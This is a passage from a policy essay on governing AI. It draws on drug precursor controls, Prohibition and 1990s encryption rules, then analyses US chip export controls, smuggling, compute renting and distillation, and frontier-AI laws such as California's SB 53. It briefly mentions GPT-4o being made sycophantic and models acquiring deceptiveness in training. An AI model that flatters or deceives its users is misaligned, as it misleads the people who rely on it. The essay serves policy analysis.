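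The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions dropped by 50% and treatment admissions by 35%. Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%. Hospital admissions for heroin, cocaine and marijuana did not change, so a general decline in drug use is unlikely to explain the result. Property crime and violent crime did not fall substantially.

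The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, hospital admissions, treatment admissions and arrests took longer, but were nearly back to their old levels within 18 months. The public health researcher Pollack, in *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*, thought suppliers had too many ways to find new manufacturing processes.

The study suggests that this may have been the DEA's greatest success in disrupting the supply of a major drug, and attributes it to "a highly concentrated input supply market". Shostack's *It's hard to change a market* quotes the same passage as evidence that the war on drugs is futile. Both readings are defensible, because halving hospital admissions for some months was a large benefit, but the trade survived.

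The closure also complicates the claim that a law binds only the law-abiding. Methamphetamine makers ignored the law throughout, but they ran short of ingredients because two registered companies had to obey it, and the DEA did not have to find any hidden laboratories. According to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, only nine factories in the world made ephedrine and the closely related pseudoephedrine. Those factories were a control point of the kind that advanced chips provide in AI.

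### Later evidence on cutting supply

*Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reviews 26 studies of controls on the chemicals used to make drugs. The studies covered 37 laws and enforcement actions, and the review classed 14 as effective and 23 as ineffective. The effective ones had large effects, such as doubling a drug's price or cutting its purity by 40%, that lasted from a few months to at least seven years.

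The count of 14 is probably a little too high, because it treats the 1995 law and the closure of the two suppliers in the same year as separate successes. One study found that hospital admissions in California fell by 48% after the law, and Dobkin and Nicosia found a fall of 50% after the closure. The two studies may largely have measured the same fall.

A 2005 American rule on mixtures containing a chemical used to make heroin failed because heroin producers apparently used the pure chemical. Other rules failed because they targeted small producers while large ones carried on. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) estimated in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* that state limits on sales of cold medicines reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%. According to Giommoni and colleagues, the limits did not change how much of the drug people used, because large producers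 did not buy their ingredients from pharmacies.

Closing hundreds of kitchen laboratories achieved less than closing two wholesalers, partly because imports replaced lost domestic production. One study in the review found that the limits more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States, but that imports from Mexico cancelled between 62% and 83% of the effect on its price.

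The review found that cocaine and heroin were easier to disrupt, although Dobkin and Nicosia had expected them to be harder because their supply was less centralised. After the United States restricted sodium permanganate, a chemical used to make cocaine, in 2006, the share of Americans who had used cocaine in the past year fell by 32% and showed little or no recovery during the years studied. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that cocaine and heroin producers have fewer substitute chemicals and cannot move as easily.

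This result needs confirmation, since most of the evidence on cocaine and heroin comes from one research team. Giommoni and colleagues propose a good test, which is to look at other countries that import their cocaine from South America. If the 2006 rule disrupted production, cocaine should have become scarcer there too.

None of the studies in the review covers fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind most recent American overdose deaths. Deaths from synthetic opioids rose more than 25-fold over 15 years to a peak of 76,000 in 2023, then fell by over a third by the end of 2024. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (*Science*, January 2026) argues that a major disruption in supply explains much of the fall, and that Chinese government action may have caused the disruption. Caulkins and Reuter, who co-wrote the paper, summarise its case for a wider audience in *What's behind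 the stunning decline in American opioid deaths?* Reuter is an unlikely defender of drug enforcement, having spent much of his career, he says, "studying the harmful consequences of prohibition" (quoted in Aziani, 2026).

The evidence for the disruption is indirect, drawn from American and Canadian government data and from drug users' discussions on Reddit. Overdose deaths fell in both countries at about the same time, which fits a shared cause better than a policy in either country. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* lists rival explanations, including programmes that make drug use safer and the possibility that many of the people at highest risk had already died. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

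A shortage can also have effects that take years to appear. Alexeev and Weatherburn (2026), in *Dual-Edged Benefits of Drug Policing*, studied Australia's sudden heroin shortage in 2001 by comparing different crimes and areas over 25 years. Crime rose by 8.4% in the first month, then declined slowly until it was about 23% lower by 2019. Someone who looked only at the first month would have concluded that the shortage did harm. The 23% figure needs some caution, because the reported decline of 1% every 13 months comes to only about 17% over 19 years.

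The long-term evidence is less encouraging. Midgette and Reuter (2024) looked at the steady annual rise in American overdose deaths over several decades and found "essentially no sign" of any policy's effect, even when the number of people in prison for drug offences climbed steeply. This is consistent with the Californian results, because a one-year fall in one drug in one state would barely show in a national total. But it suggests that brief successes against one drug after another did not add up to a lasting solution.

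### Drinking under Prohibition

The United States banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933. Bootleggers did not report their sales, so economists have to estimate alcohol consumption from its effects. *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) used statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime to estimate that consumption fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose over the next several years to 60–70%. Consumption was almost unchanged just after repeal and took years to return to roughly its level before the ban.

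That would mean Prohibition was still preventing about a third of drinking after bootleggers had organised themselves. Other estimates are lower. Dills and Miron used deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking can cause, and found that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis by about 10–20%. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it. He suggested that people may have wanted alcohol more because it was forbidden, or that bootleggers' costs were too low for prices to rise much.

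Miron worked on all three studies, so the range reflects poor data more than disagreement between supporters and opponents of Prohibition. Cirrhosis develops over many years, so its rates lag behind changes in drinking. The starting point also matters, because consumption per person was already falling before the ban, as the Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* notes. The paper adds that Americans spent more on alcohol during Prohibition than before it.

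If prices rose, people could have spent more on alcohol while drinking less. But the money went to criminals, which is a harm of a ban that only partly works. Prohibition probably reduced drinking, most of all at the start, but never came close to ending it.

### Do bans make products stronger?

The claim about strength is called the "iron law of prohibition". Filter's *Infographic* traces it to the cannabis activist Richard Cowan, who wrote in 1986 that more intense law enforcement raises the potency of banned substances. A smuggler who can hide only one suitcase earns more by filling it with spirits than with beer.

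Opioids are the best evidence for the iron law of prohibition. American authorities tightened control of prescription painkillers without expanding treatment for pain and addiction. *Shifting drug markets in North America* describes how counterfeit pills, heroin and eventually fentanyl followed. Canadian police now seize carfentanil, which is stronger than fentanyl, more often than heroin. *Fentanyl concentrations in unregulated opioids and the blood of drug toxicity decedents*, a study from British Columbia, calls fentanyl's replacement of heroin a prime example of the law.

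Legal products have become stronger too. Keith Humphreys, a Stanford psychiatry professor, gave cannabis and wine as examples in an interview with Undark (2023). *An update on cannabis products, cannabinoid content, plant type, and prices* reports that most cannabis flower on Washington state's legal market contained more than 20% THC, the main intoxicating ingredient, and that the market share of inhalable extracts grew by 145.8% after legalisation. *‘Narconomics,’ not prohibition, is behind the rise in synthetic drugs*, a 2025 opinion piece on QOSHE, argues that ordinary economics explains such changes better than enforcement does.

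Prohibition may be partly responsible for stronger cannabis. *Cannabis, psychosis, and violence* reports that cannabis typically contained 2–4% THC from the 1960s to the 1980s, when it was illegal, so some of the later increase may have begun under the ban. This suggests that growers have reasons to make a stronger product whether or not it is legal.

Shortages of ingredients seem to make drugs weaker instead. Methamphetamine fell to 20% purity after the 1995 closure, and the recent disruption made fentanyl less potent as well as scarcer, according to Bloomberg's *US Overdose Deaths Drop as Fentanyl Supply Weakens, Study Finds* (2026). Dealers want a compact product when they have to get it past the police, but they dilute the drug when they cannot get enough of it. Whether a ban strengthens or weakens a drug may therefore depend on which stage of supply it disrupts.

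The closest equivalent to potency in AI is how much a model can do with a given amount of computing power. Developers already want efficient models because they are cheaper to run, just as growers wanted stronger cannabis after legalisation. A limit on computing power would give developers another reason to build small, efficient models, which are also the hardest to control once published. The drug evidence cannot show how much a limit would add to the existing incentive.

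### Training a model and copying one

| | Illegal drugs | Training a frontier model | Copying a published model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first unit | Modest for a small laboratory | Very high | Already paid by the developer |
| Cost of each further unit | More ingredients and labour | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Capable producers | Very many | A small group of companies | Anyone with storage and a connection |
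| Visibility | Small laboratories are easy to hide | Needs a large data centre | Easy to hide |
| Demand | Persistent, often from dependent users | A few companies and governments that want the best model | Many ordinary users and some criminals |
| Legal substitutes | Poor ones for many users | Smaller or licensed models | Good ones, except for people who want no safeguards |
| After a seizure | That batch is gone, but producers make more | The work stops unless someone kept a copy | Every other copy still works |

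Drug producers have to keep buying ingredients because customers use up what they make. The 1995 closure worked within months because the producers' supplies ran out. Using Kimi K3 does not use it up, and someone who has downloaded it can send a copy to somebody else in about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. In this respect copying a model is harder to stop than selling a drug, although someone who loses the hardware for a model as large as K3 may have trouble replacing it.

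Training a frontier model is much easier to stop than making methamphetamine, which a cook can resume in a different kitchen. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing power, and few organisations can spend that much without chip suppliers, power companies or the press noticing. If a government stops a training run and secures the weights, nobody else can continue from them. Another company could train a similar model, but it would need its own money, staff and data centre. These advantages shrink as it becomes cheaper to train a model with a given ability, and they disappear once somebody publishes the weights.

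Demand for AI models also differs from demand for drugs. People dependent on heroin do not usually switch to something legal because the police have raised its price. A hospital that wants to summarise patients' notes does not need a particular model and will probably accept an approved one that works nearly as well, and so will the student. If K3 became illegal, most of the people who kept it would be those who needed a model without safeguards, wanted privacy or distrusted the government. The fraudster would be among them, so the number of users could fall sharply while the number of dangerous users hardly changed.

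Substitutes can also come from outside the country that imposes the ban, as the Fable shutdown reminded foreign businesses. According to a Lawfare article, Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think already build on Qwen. American controls on methamphetamine ingredients likewise increased imports from Mexico.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Some opponents of restrictions on AI prefer to compare them with American controls on encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages secret. The government classed strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. When the encryption program PGP came out in the early 1990s, federal investigations followed. *Restricting Dangerous Research* recounts that the rules kept Peter Junger, a law professor, from admitting foreign students to a class. He sued and won. In 2000 the Clinton administration removed most restrictions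 on exporting retail and open-source encryption.

ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* concludes that governments cannot control the export of mathematics, especially once researchers have published it and competitors can rebuild it. CEPA's *Curbing Code* reports that the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, used the same history to warn against export controls on open-source technology. Writing for the Atlantic Council against the proposed ban on Chinese models, the lawyer JP Schnapper-Casteras cited Washington's alarm about Bitcoin around 2021 as another example. In his view, the government each time found a misuse, treated the technology itself as the threat and moved too quickly to prohibit it. He wants regulators to focus on "conduct, not code".

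Published weights are more like encryption software than like drugs. Weights and encryption software are both files that people can copy for almost nothing, send across a border in secret and use without using them up. The problem Junger had with his foreign students also reappeared in June 2026, when the order against Fable and Mythos barred Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lawfare reports that as much as 70% of the technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad.

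The comparison does not work for training. A good programmer could write strong encryption software from a published paper on an ordinary computer, so when one company's product was restricted, many others could still make an equivalent. Training a frontier model takes computing power that no one gets from reading a paper. *Restricting Dangerous Research* treats the encryption controls as a warning about how easily such rules fail, but it also cautions that AI in 2025 differs from the cryptography of the last century.

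The possible harms also differ. Encryption mostly protects whoever uses it, and a criminal with a secure phone still has to plan and carry out the crime. When strong encryption spread, bank customers and shoppers gained a great deal, while police lost access to some messages. A model that could help one person make a biological weapon could do much more harm. The end of the encryption controls shows that governments struggle to contain useful software, but not that losing control of every kind of software is safe.

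Schnapper-Casteras's rule about conduct suits fraud and other crimes that the police can investigate afterwards. He also supports restricting access to advanced chips and large-scale computing for organisations that the government has barred from having them. This exception is sensible because prosecuting someone after a catastrophe does little for the victims.

### What halving the danger achieves

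Researchers judge drug policy by total harm. When hospital admissions fell by half in 1995, the policy had prevented half of the harm they were measuring, even though thousands of people still used the drug. The same test suits the bank letters and sexual images described earlier, but it can mislead when one person is enough to cause a disaster.

Suppose 1,000 people act independently, and each has a 0.2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The expected number of disasters is two, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. If a ban removes half of these people, the expected number falls to one, but the chance of at least one is still about 63%. A ban as effective as Prohibition in its later years would leave 65% of them, and the chance would be about 73%.

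These figures assume that everyone is equally dangerous, which makes the ban look more effective. Suppose instead that 100 determined people each have a 0.02 probability of causing a disaster, the other 900 pose no danger, and the ban stops 500 of the harmless ones. The ban again halves the number of users, but the chance of a disaster is still about 87%. If success is measured only by how many people stopped using a model, a ban that prevented nothing could appear to have worked.

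A ban that stops only some dangerous people is still worth having, because it lowers the expected number of disasters. Making attacks harder can also help, even if everyone still tries, because halving each person's chance of success has almost the same effect as halving the number of people who try.

Delaying the first disaster is also valuable. In the example with equally dangerous people, the average wait for the first disaster is about six months with 1,000 people and about a year with 500. If defenders need six months to prepare, halving the number of dangerous people raises their chance of finishing in time from about 37% to about 61%, a substantial improvement even though a disaster within the year remains more likely than not.

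An article in Just Security similarly concedes that export controls may gain time and make it harder for a rival to reach the frontier, although they are unlikely to succeed once open models and the people who adapt them have spread around the world. How long a control's effects last is therefore important in judging it. This varied in the drug cases, where methamphetamine prices recovered in four months but cocaine use apparently stayed down for years.

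## Controlling chips instead of copies: US export controls since 2022

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to control AI by restricting which advanced chips companies may sell to China. This is similar to controlling the ingredients of a drug. Methamphetamine makers ran short of ingredients in 1995 because two wholesalers had to obey the law. Nobody can recall Kimi K3's weights, but a company that wants to train a successor or serve K3 to millions of people also needs a great many accelerators, which can't be downloaded as weights can.

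### Why chips are easier to control than weights

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for governing AI through its hardware, arguing that governments can detect, withhold and count computing power. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity, and the paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and a chip doing one customer's work is unavailable to others, neither of which is true of published weights. Chips also have known speeds, so a rule can set a threshold that an inspector can check.

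Very few companies make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre accelerators when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

They do not claim that this would control every use of AI, because a single copy of a finished model needs so little computing power that the machine running it is extremely difficult to find. They recommend leaving small-scale computing unregulated, partly to protect privacy. For large-scale computing, they discuss an international register of chips, reports from cloud companies about big training runs, and hardware that would start a risky run only if several parties agreed.

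The United States has built very little of this. Its export controls determine which countries' companies can get advanced chips, but an American laboratory can train any model it likes on chips it buys at home. The controls are therefore good evidence of whether a government can withhold computing power, but only weak evidence of whether it could use that control to make AI safer.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

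Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that US chip export controls have not tightened steadily since 2022. BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them |
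| January 2025 | The Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it will not enforce that rule |
| January 2026 | BIS starts considering sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China |
| 19 November 2026 | A rule on renting chips to Chinese companies takes effect and formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule |

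The Diffusion Rule would have limited most countries to 50,000 advanced chips a year unless buyers met security conditions, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025).

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The chip is two generations behind Nvidia's best, but a dozen can hold K3. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included independent testing in the United States, a 25% tariff and a limit on sales to China of half the number shipped to American customers.

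By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell (Associated Press, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026), but deliveries were still negligible in mid-July (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026).

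The remaining obstacle was Beijing, which wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August under Chinese import licences, but they had to keep most of the chips Washington had allowed them outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In November about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong pending permission to cross the border. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China without giving a reason, having sold $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter.

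Beijing therefore held up many of the chips that Washington had approved. The approvals show that a government can reopen a control point it has closed. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that the head of BIS had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

Congress may make such reversals harder. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the AI Overwatch Act would let lawmakers scrutinise any loosening of the controls more closely, the Chip Security Act would make chip companies track where their products are, and the Match Act would press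 allies to stop selling chipmaking machines to China.

### How many chips got through

The most careful public estimate of smuggling comes from the Washington think tank CNAS, which in 2025 estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody records smuggled chips, so researchers have to start with the cases that reporters and prosecutors have found and make assumptions about how many they missed. Smuggling within this range could be anything from a minor leak to a serious failure of the controls, and quoting only the middle figure hides that uncertainty. Even so, BIS later approved about six times the middle estimate for legal sale.

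Individual smuggling allegations are hard to check. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek had trained a model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek Accused of Using Smuggled Nvidia Chips* (2025), smugglers allegedly set up servers in South-East Asian data centres, let Nvidia and its partners inspect them, then took them apart and rebuilt them in China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called it far-fetched.

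A year later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to two House committees behind closed doors. Representative Gregory Meeks said afterwards that Huang had acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, which he had previously denied, but had not specifically said they were Nvidia's (WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026)). This is Meeks's account, and the committees had not yet published a transcript.

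The allegation about Moonshot came from Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science policy, who wrote in July 2026 that the company had acquired servers with Blackwell chips and was using them in Thailand, probably to train its models. Moonshot did not comment, according to Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia vetados* (2026), and Kratsios published no evidence that would let outsiders determine whether this was true. The word "acquired" matters because American rules already restricted exports of these chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever it wanted to put them, but had not clearly stopped such a company from renting them from somebody else.

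### Renting instead of smuggling

Renting was a larger gap in the controls than smuggling. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the customer received no chip, software or technology. A Chinese developer could therefore rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia without smuggling any into China.

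The rule of 19 November is meant to close this gap. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows, or is aware of a high probability, that the data centre will give companies based in China, or in about 20 other restricted countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

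The 750-chip limit applies to a single data centre, or to several that are linked and share work. This should restrict training more than running a finished model. A company training one large model needs its chips to work together, so spreading them over several sites would probably make those sites "linked". A company that only wants to answer users' questions can run separate copies of the model in separate places. It could rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres and, on a literal reading, stay below the limit. BIS could still intervene, because the rule lets it notify a supplier that particular chips need a licence.

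The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. The House passed the bill in January, but the Senate did not vote on it. A data-centre company that challenges the rule can also cite BIS's earlier advice.

### Did the controls slow China down?

Chinese developers have said that they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its technical report on V3.2, published in late 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. This admission is probably stronger evidence than Liang's statement, because companies have reasons to complain about export controls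 but don't usually volunteer that their product is worse.

The price Moonshot was willing to pay is better evidence. In August it signed contracts to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, and the filings valued each server at 13.5 million yuan, about four and a half times the American price (The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*, citing Bloomberg). A high price suggests scarcity, as it did for methamphetamine in 1995, but this is a single set of contracts covering only 256 chips, at eight per server, and the valuation may include more than the hardware.

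Moonshot also looked for Blackwell chips in Europe, in groups of 8,000 or more. Infobae, reporting CNBC's interviews with four unnamed sources, says that under one proposal it would have paid 30–50% more up front than a non-Chinese customer. Two of the sources said Moonshot mainly wanted the chips to serve its users, and none knew of a completed deal.

Graylin and Rosenwasser, who criticize the controls, argue that three years of restrictions did not open a lasting gap between American and Chinese models. In their view the gap narrowed, and the controls may have caused this by forcing China to develop cheaper methods and then give the results away. Nvidia's Huang argues that keeping American chips out of China hands Huawei a protected market (EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026)). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario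 Amodei, thinks the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment for making them. Both companies have a commercial interest in the question, since Nvidia would profit from the sales and Anthropic competes with the companies that would use the chips.

Beijing itself protected Huawei's market, which weakens Huang's argument. When Washington allowed exports of the H200, Chinese officials kept most of the chips out. Huang could answer that three years of controls had taught Beijing not to rely on American supplies, and he may be right. But then lifting the controls would no longer undo their effect, so this answer gives little reason to lift them.

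The gap between American and Chinese models is limited evidence for or against the controls. One estimate puts open models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, roughly six months behind closed ones for several years. On that estimate, the gap has not widened as supporters of the controls hoped, nor has it clearly narrowed as Graylin and Rosenwasser describe. It is also hard to compare the gap before and after the controls, because ChatGPT came out less than two months after they began. Chinese companies also had stockpiled chips, weaker Nvidia chips that they could buy legally, and rented machines abroad. A shortage that began gradually would not show up as a sudden break in test scores.

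The efficiency of Chinese models does not show whether a chip shortage is holding their developers back, since both sides would expect a laboratory with too few chips to learn to use them well. The two sides would expect different responses to a change in supply. If the shortage is holding developers back, a sudden cut should delay their next models, make them ration access or raise prices, and leave them further behind within a year or so. If they have adequate substitutes, they should carry on with Huawei's chips and refuse to pay much extra for Nvidia's.

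The H200 licences might have provided a test in the other direction, but too few of the chips arrived. The remote-access rule is a better test. It came suddenly, and data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If the next Kimi model arrives on time and costs no more to use, that would count against the idea that rented Nvidia chips were essential. The result will still be hard to interpret, because ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful graphics cards, which could replace some of the computing capacity they lose. An order of that size also suggests that Chinese chips were not yet meeting demand.

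On the evidence so far, the controls have probably both made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese laboratories and strengthened Beijing's resolve to do without American chips. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* similarly concludes that such controls impose costs and delays but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

### Needing fewer chips

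Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the amount needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. If a model takes 16,000 chips to train today, at that rate an equally good one would take 2,000 in two years and 250 in four. After about three years, the number would fall below the 750 chips that a Chinese company can now rent in one data centre without anyone needing a licence.

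Whether better methods defeat the controls depends on what the controls are for. If the aim is to keep China behind, the controls can still work, because whoever has more chips can use the same methods to move further ahead. If the aim is to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach, such as real help with a biological weapon, chip controls can only delay access, because the ability takes less computing power to develop every year and remains just as dangerous.

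According to Caputo, laws and controls assumed that developers improve models mainly by enlarging the first stage of training, which takes an enormous number of chips in one place. He argued in 2025 that this approach was reaching its limits and that companies were turning to "reasoning", in which a model does more computing each time it answers. That would make it harder to predict a model's capabilities from its training run. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters suggest that size still matters. Reasoning also uses a lot of chips once millions of people are asking questions, so the shortage moves from training models to serving users, which is where Moonshot's shortage appears to have been.

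### Training over many sites

A developer might also avoid attention by spreading a training run over many small sites. The sites all adjust the same weights, so they have to exchange their changes. Ordinary training would require an exchange after every step, and sending a file the size of K3 takes hours even over a fast connection. Newer methods reduce this communication by letting each site work alone for many steps and then send a compressed summary.

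These methods work on a modest scale. In early 2026 a group called Covenant AI reported training a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, using computers that participants contributed. K3 has almost 40 times as many parameters. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest runs of this kind used about a thousandth of the computing power of frontier runs. Their computing power was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about 5-fold at the frontier. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five years. That seems unlikely, since the organisers would have to find thousands of times more hardware, and people who own that many accelerators can usually rent them out instead.

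Distributed training makes the large data centre unnecessary, so it is harder to detect by satellite or electricity bill. But it needs at least as many chips, and someone still has to buy them. It therefore weakens controls on chip sales less than controls on data centres. Location tracking, which Nvidia said in late November it would require of some foreign cloud companies, would help address both distributed training and smuggling.

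### Learning from another model's answers

Chip rules do not stop distillation, which lets a laboratory with fewer chips benefit from computing power a competitor has already used. Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3.

The dates cast some doubt on that claim. Fable was available to the public for about three days in June, before the government had it switched off, and for about two weeks in July before Moonshot introduced K3. Moonshot could have used it in the last stage of training, when relatively few good examples can change a model a great deal, but Fable can't have been the source of most of K3's knowledge.

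The 16 million exchanges that three Chinese laboratories extracted from Claude could not have supplied most of a model's training data either. Even at 10,000 tokens each, a generous estimate, they would total 160 billion tokens, about 1% of the roughly 15 trillion that Caputo says leading models train on. A laboratory would still need the chips to train on the rest. Distillation probably helps developers who already have a large model catch up with the leading ones, so it is a serious problem for a policy of staying six months ahead but a much smaller one for a policy of limiting who can train large models at all.

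The remedy also lies outside chip controls, because only the company that hosts the model can see when thousands of accounts are asking it suspiciously systematic questions. Once the company publishes the model's weights, it can no longer see this.

### Who a chip rule can reach

Chip controls work best against a company that wants to train a model near the frontier or serve one to a whole country. Both require thousands of accelerators for months or years, and the company has to get them from a supplier that regulators can identify and fine.

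Chip controls work badly against anyone with modest needs. K3 is about as large as published models get, and it fits on two eight-chip servers. A criminal group that wanted to run one copy would need only about 2% of the 750 chips that trigger the new rule, and the rule applies only to customers with ties to the restricted countries. The fraudster from the earlier example could use the smaller gpt-oss model, which runs on a good laptop, and governments are unlikely to ration laptops.

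## Whom the law makes responsible: California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act

Export controls can limit who trains a large model, but they do not determine who must test it, report its failures or pay for the damage it does. Legislators who want to assign those duties have to choose criteria for who the law covers, such as the size of a company, the features of a model, or what a person does with one. California and the European Union both combine these criteria, and both place few duties on people who alter a model that somebody else trained.

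### Companies, models or uses

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should apply to large developers. Its sample wording covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought that five to ten American firms were working at the frontier. A law of this kind could deal with risks that are not features of any model, such as someone stealing a secret training method or an employee sabotaging a company's safety systems.

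They compare AI developers with banks. American law approves drugs one at a time because a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, so the law supervises the bank itself. The comparison fits hosted models well, since OpenAI made GPT-4o sycophantic over two days in April 2025 without launching a new product. It fits published weights less well, because people outside the company can change them.

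Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example of the wrong approach is SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid disasters if they trained models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That month OpenAI released o1, which relied on reasoning rather than a much larger training run. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, though its training almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

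Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is also hard to count. A developer might use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a run that failed halfway, and a law has to specify whether those operations count. Two states with the same threshold could therefore disagree about which models exceed it. Developers would also have a reason to keep their totals just under the threshold. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on defining frontier AI, compare this to splitting a large bank transaction into smaller ones because American banks must report any above $10,000.

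Regulating how AI is used has different problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments from companies using AI in many kinds of decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and health care. Its definition of a decision was so broad that a firm might have needed an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Users are also unlikely to detect a fault that a model acquires in training, such as deceptiveness.

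Colorado has since retreated from a broad law of this type. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), the state replaced its AI act in May with a narrower one about notices, explanations and appeals, and a court order has paused enforcement. These protections are still useful to someone denied a loan by an automated system, and a rule about frontier developers would not provide them.

The case for regulating large companies is partly persuasive, but spending is also a proxy for danger. If a developer built an equally dangerous model for $900 million, the $1 billion test would miss it. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that frontier companies change more slowly than their models, so legislators would need to revise the test less often. They also think courts could deal with a company that split its spending among subsidiaries, as they already do in banking and labour law.

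They say much less about dangerous models that come from smaller firms or from people who modify published weights. They accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread widely, and admit, "we do not have any very good answer". Strict rules on possessing powerful models might then be necessary, but they worry that such rules would threaten personal liberty and doubt that they would work for long without international agreement. They would still regulate the largest developers, and would also spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure. That seems right, since difficulty in regulating smaller developers is no reason to leave the largest ones unsupervised.

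### What SB 53 requires

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but mostly requires companies to disclose what they do. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the text, defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model above the threshold. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

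| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Publish a basic report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | All frontier developers |
| Report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it | All frontier developers |
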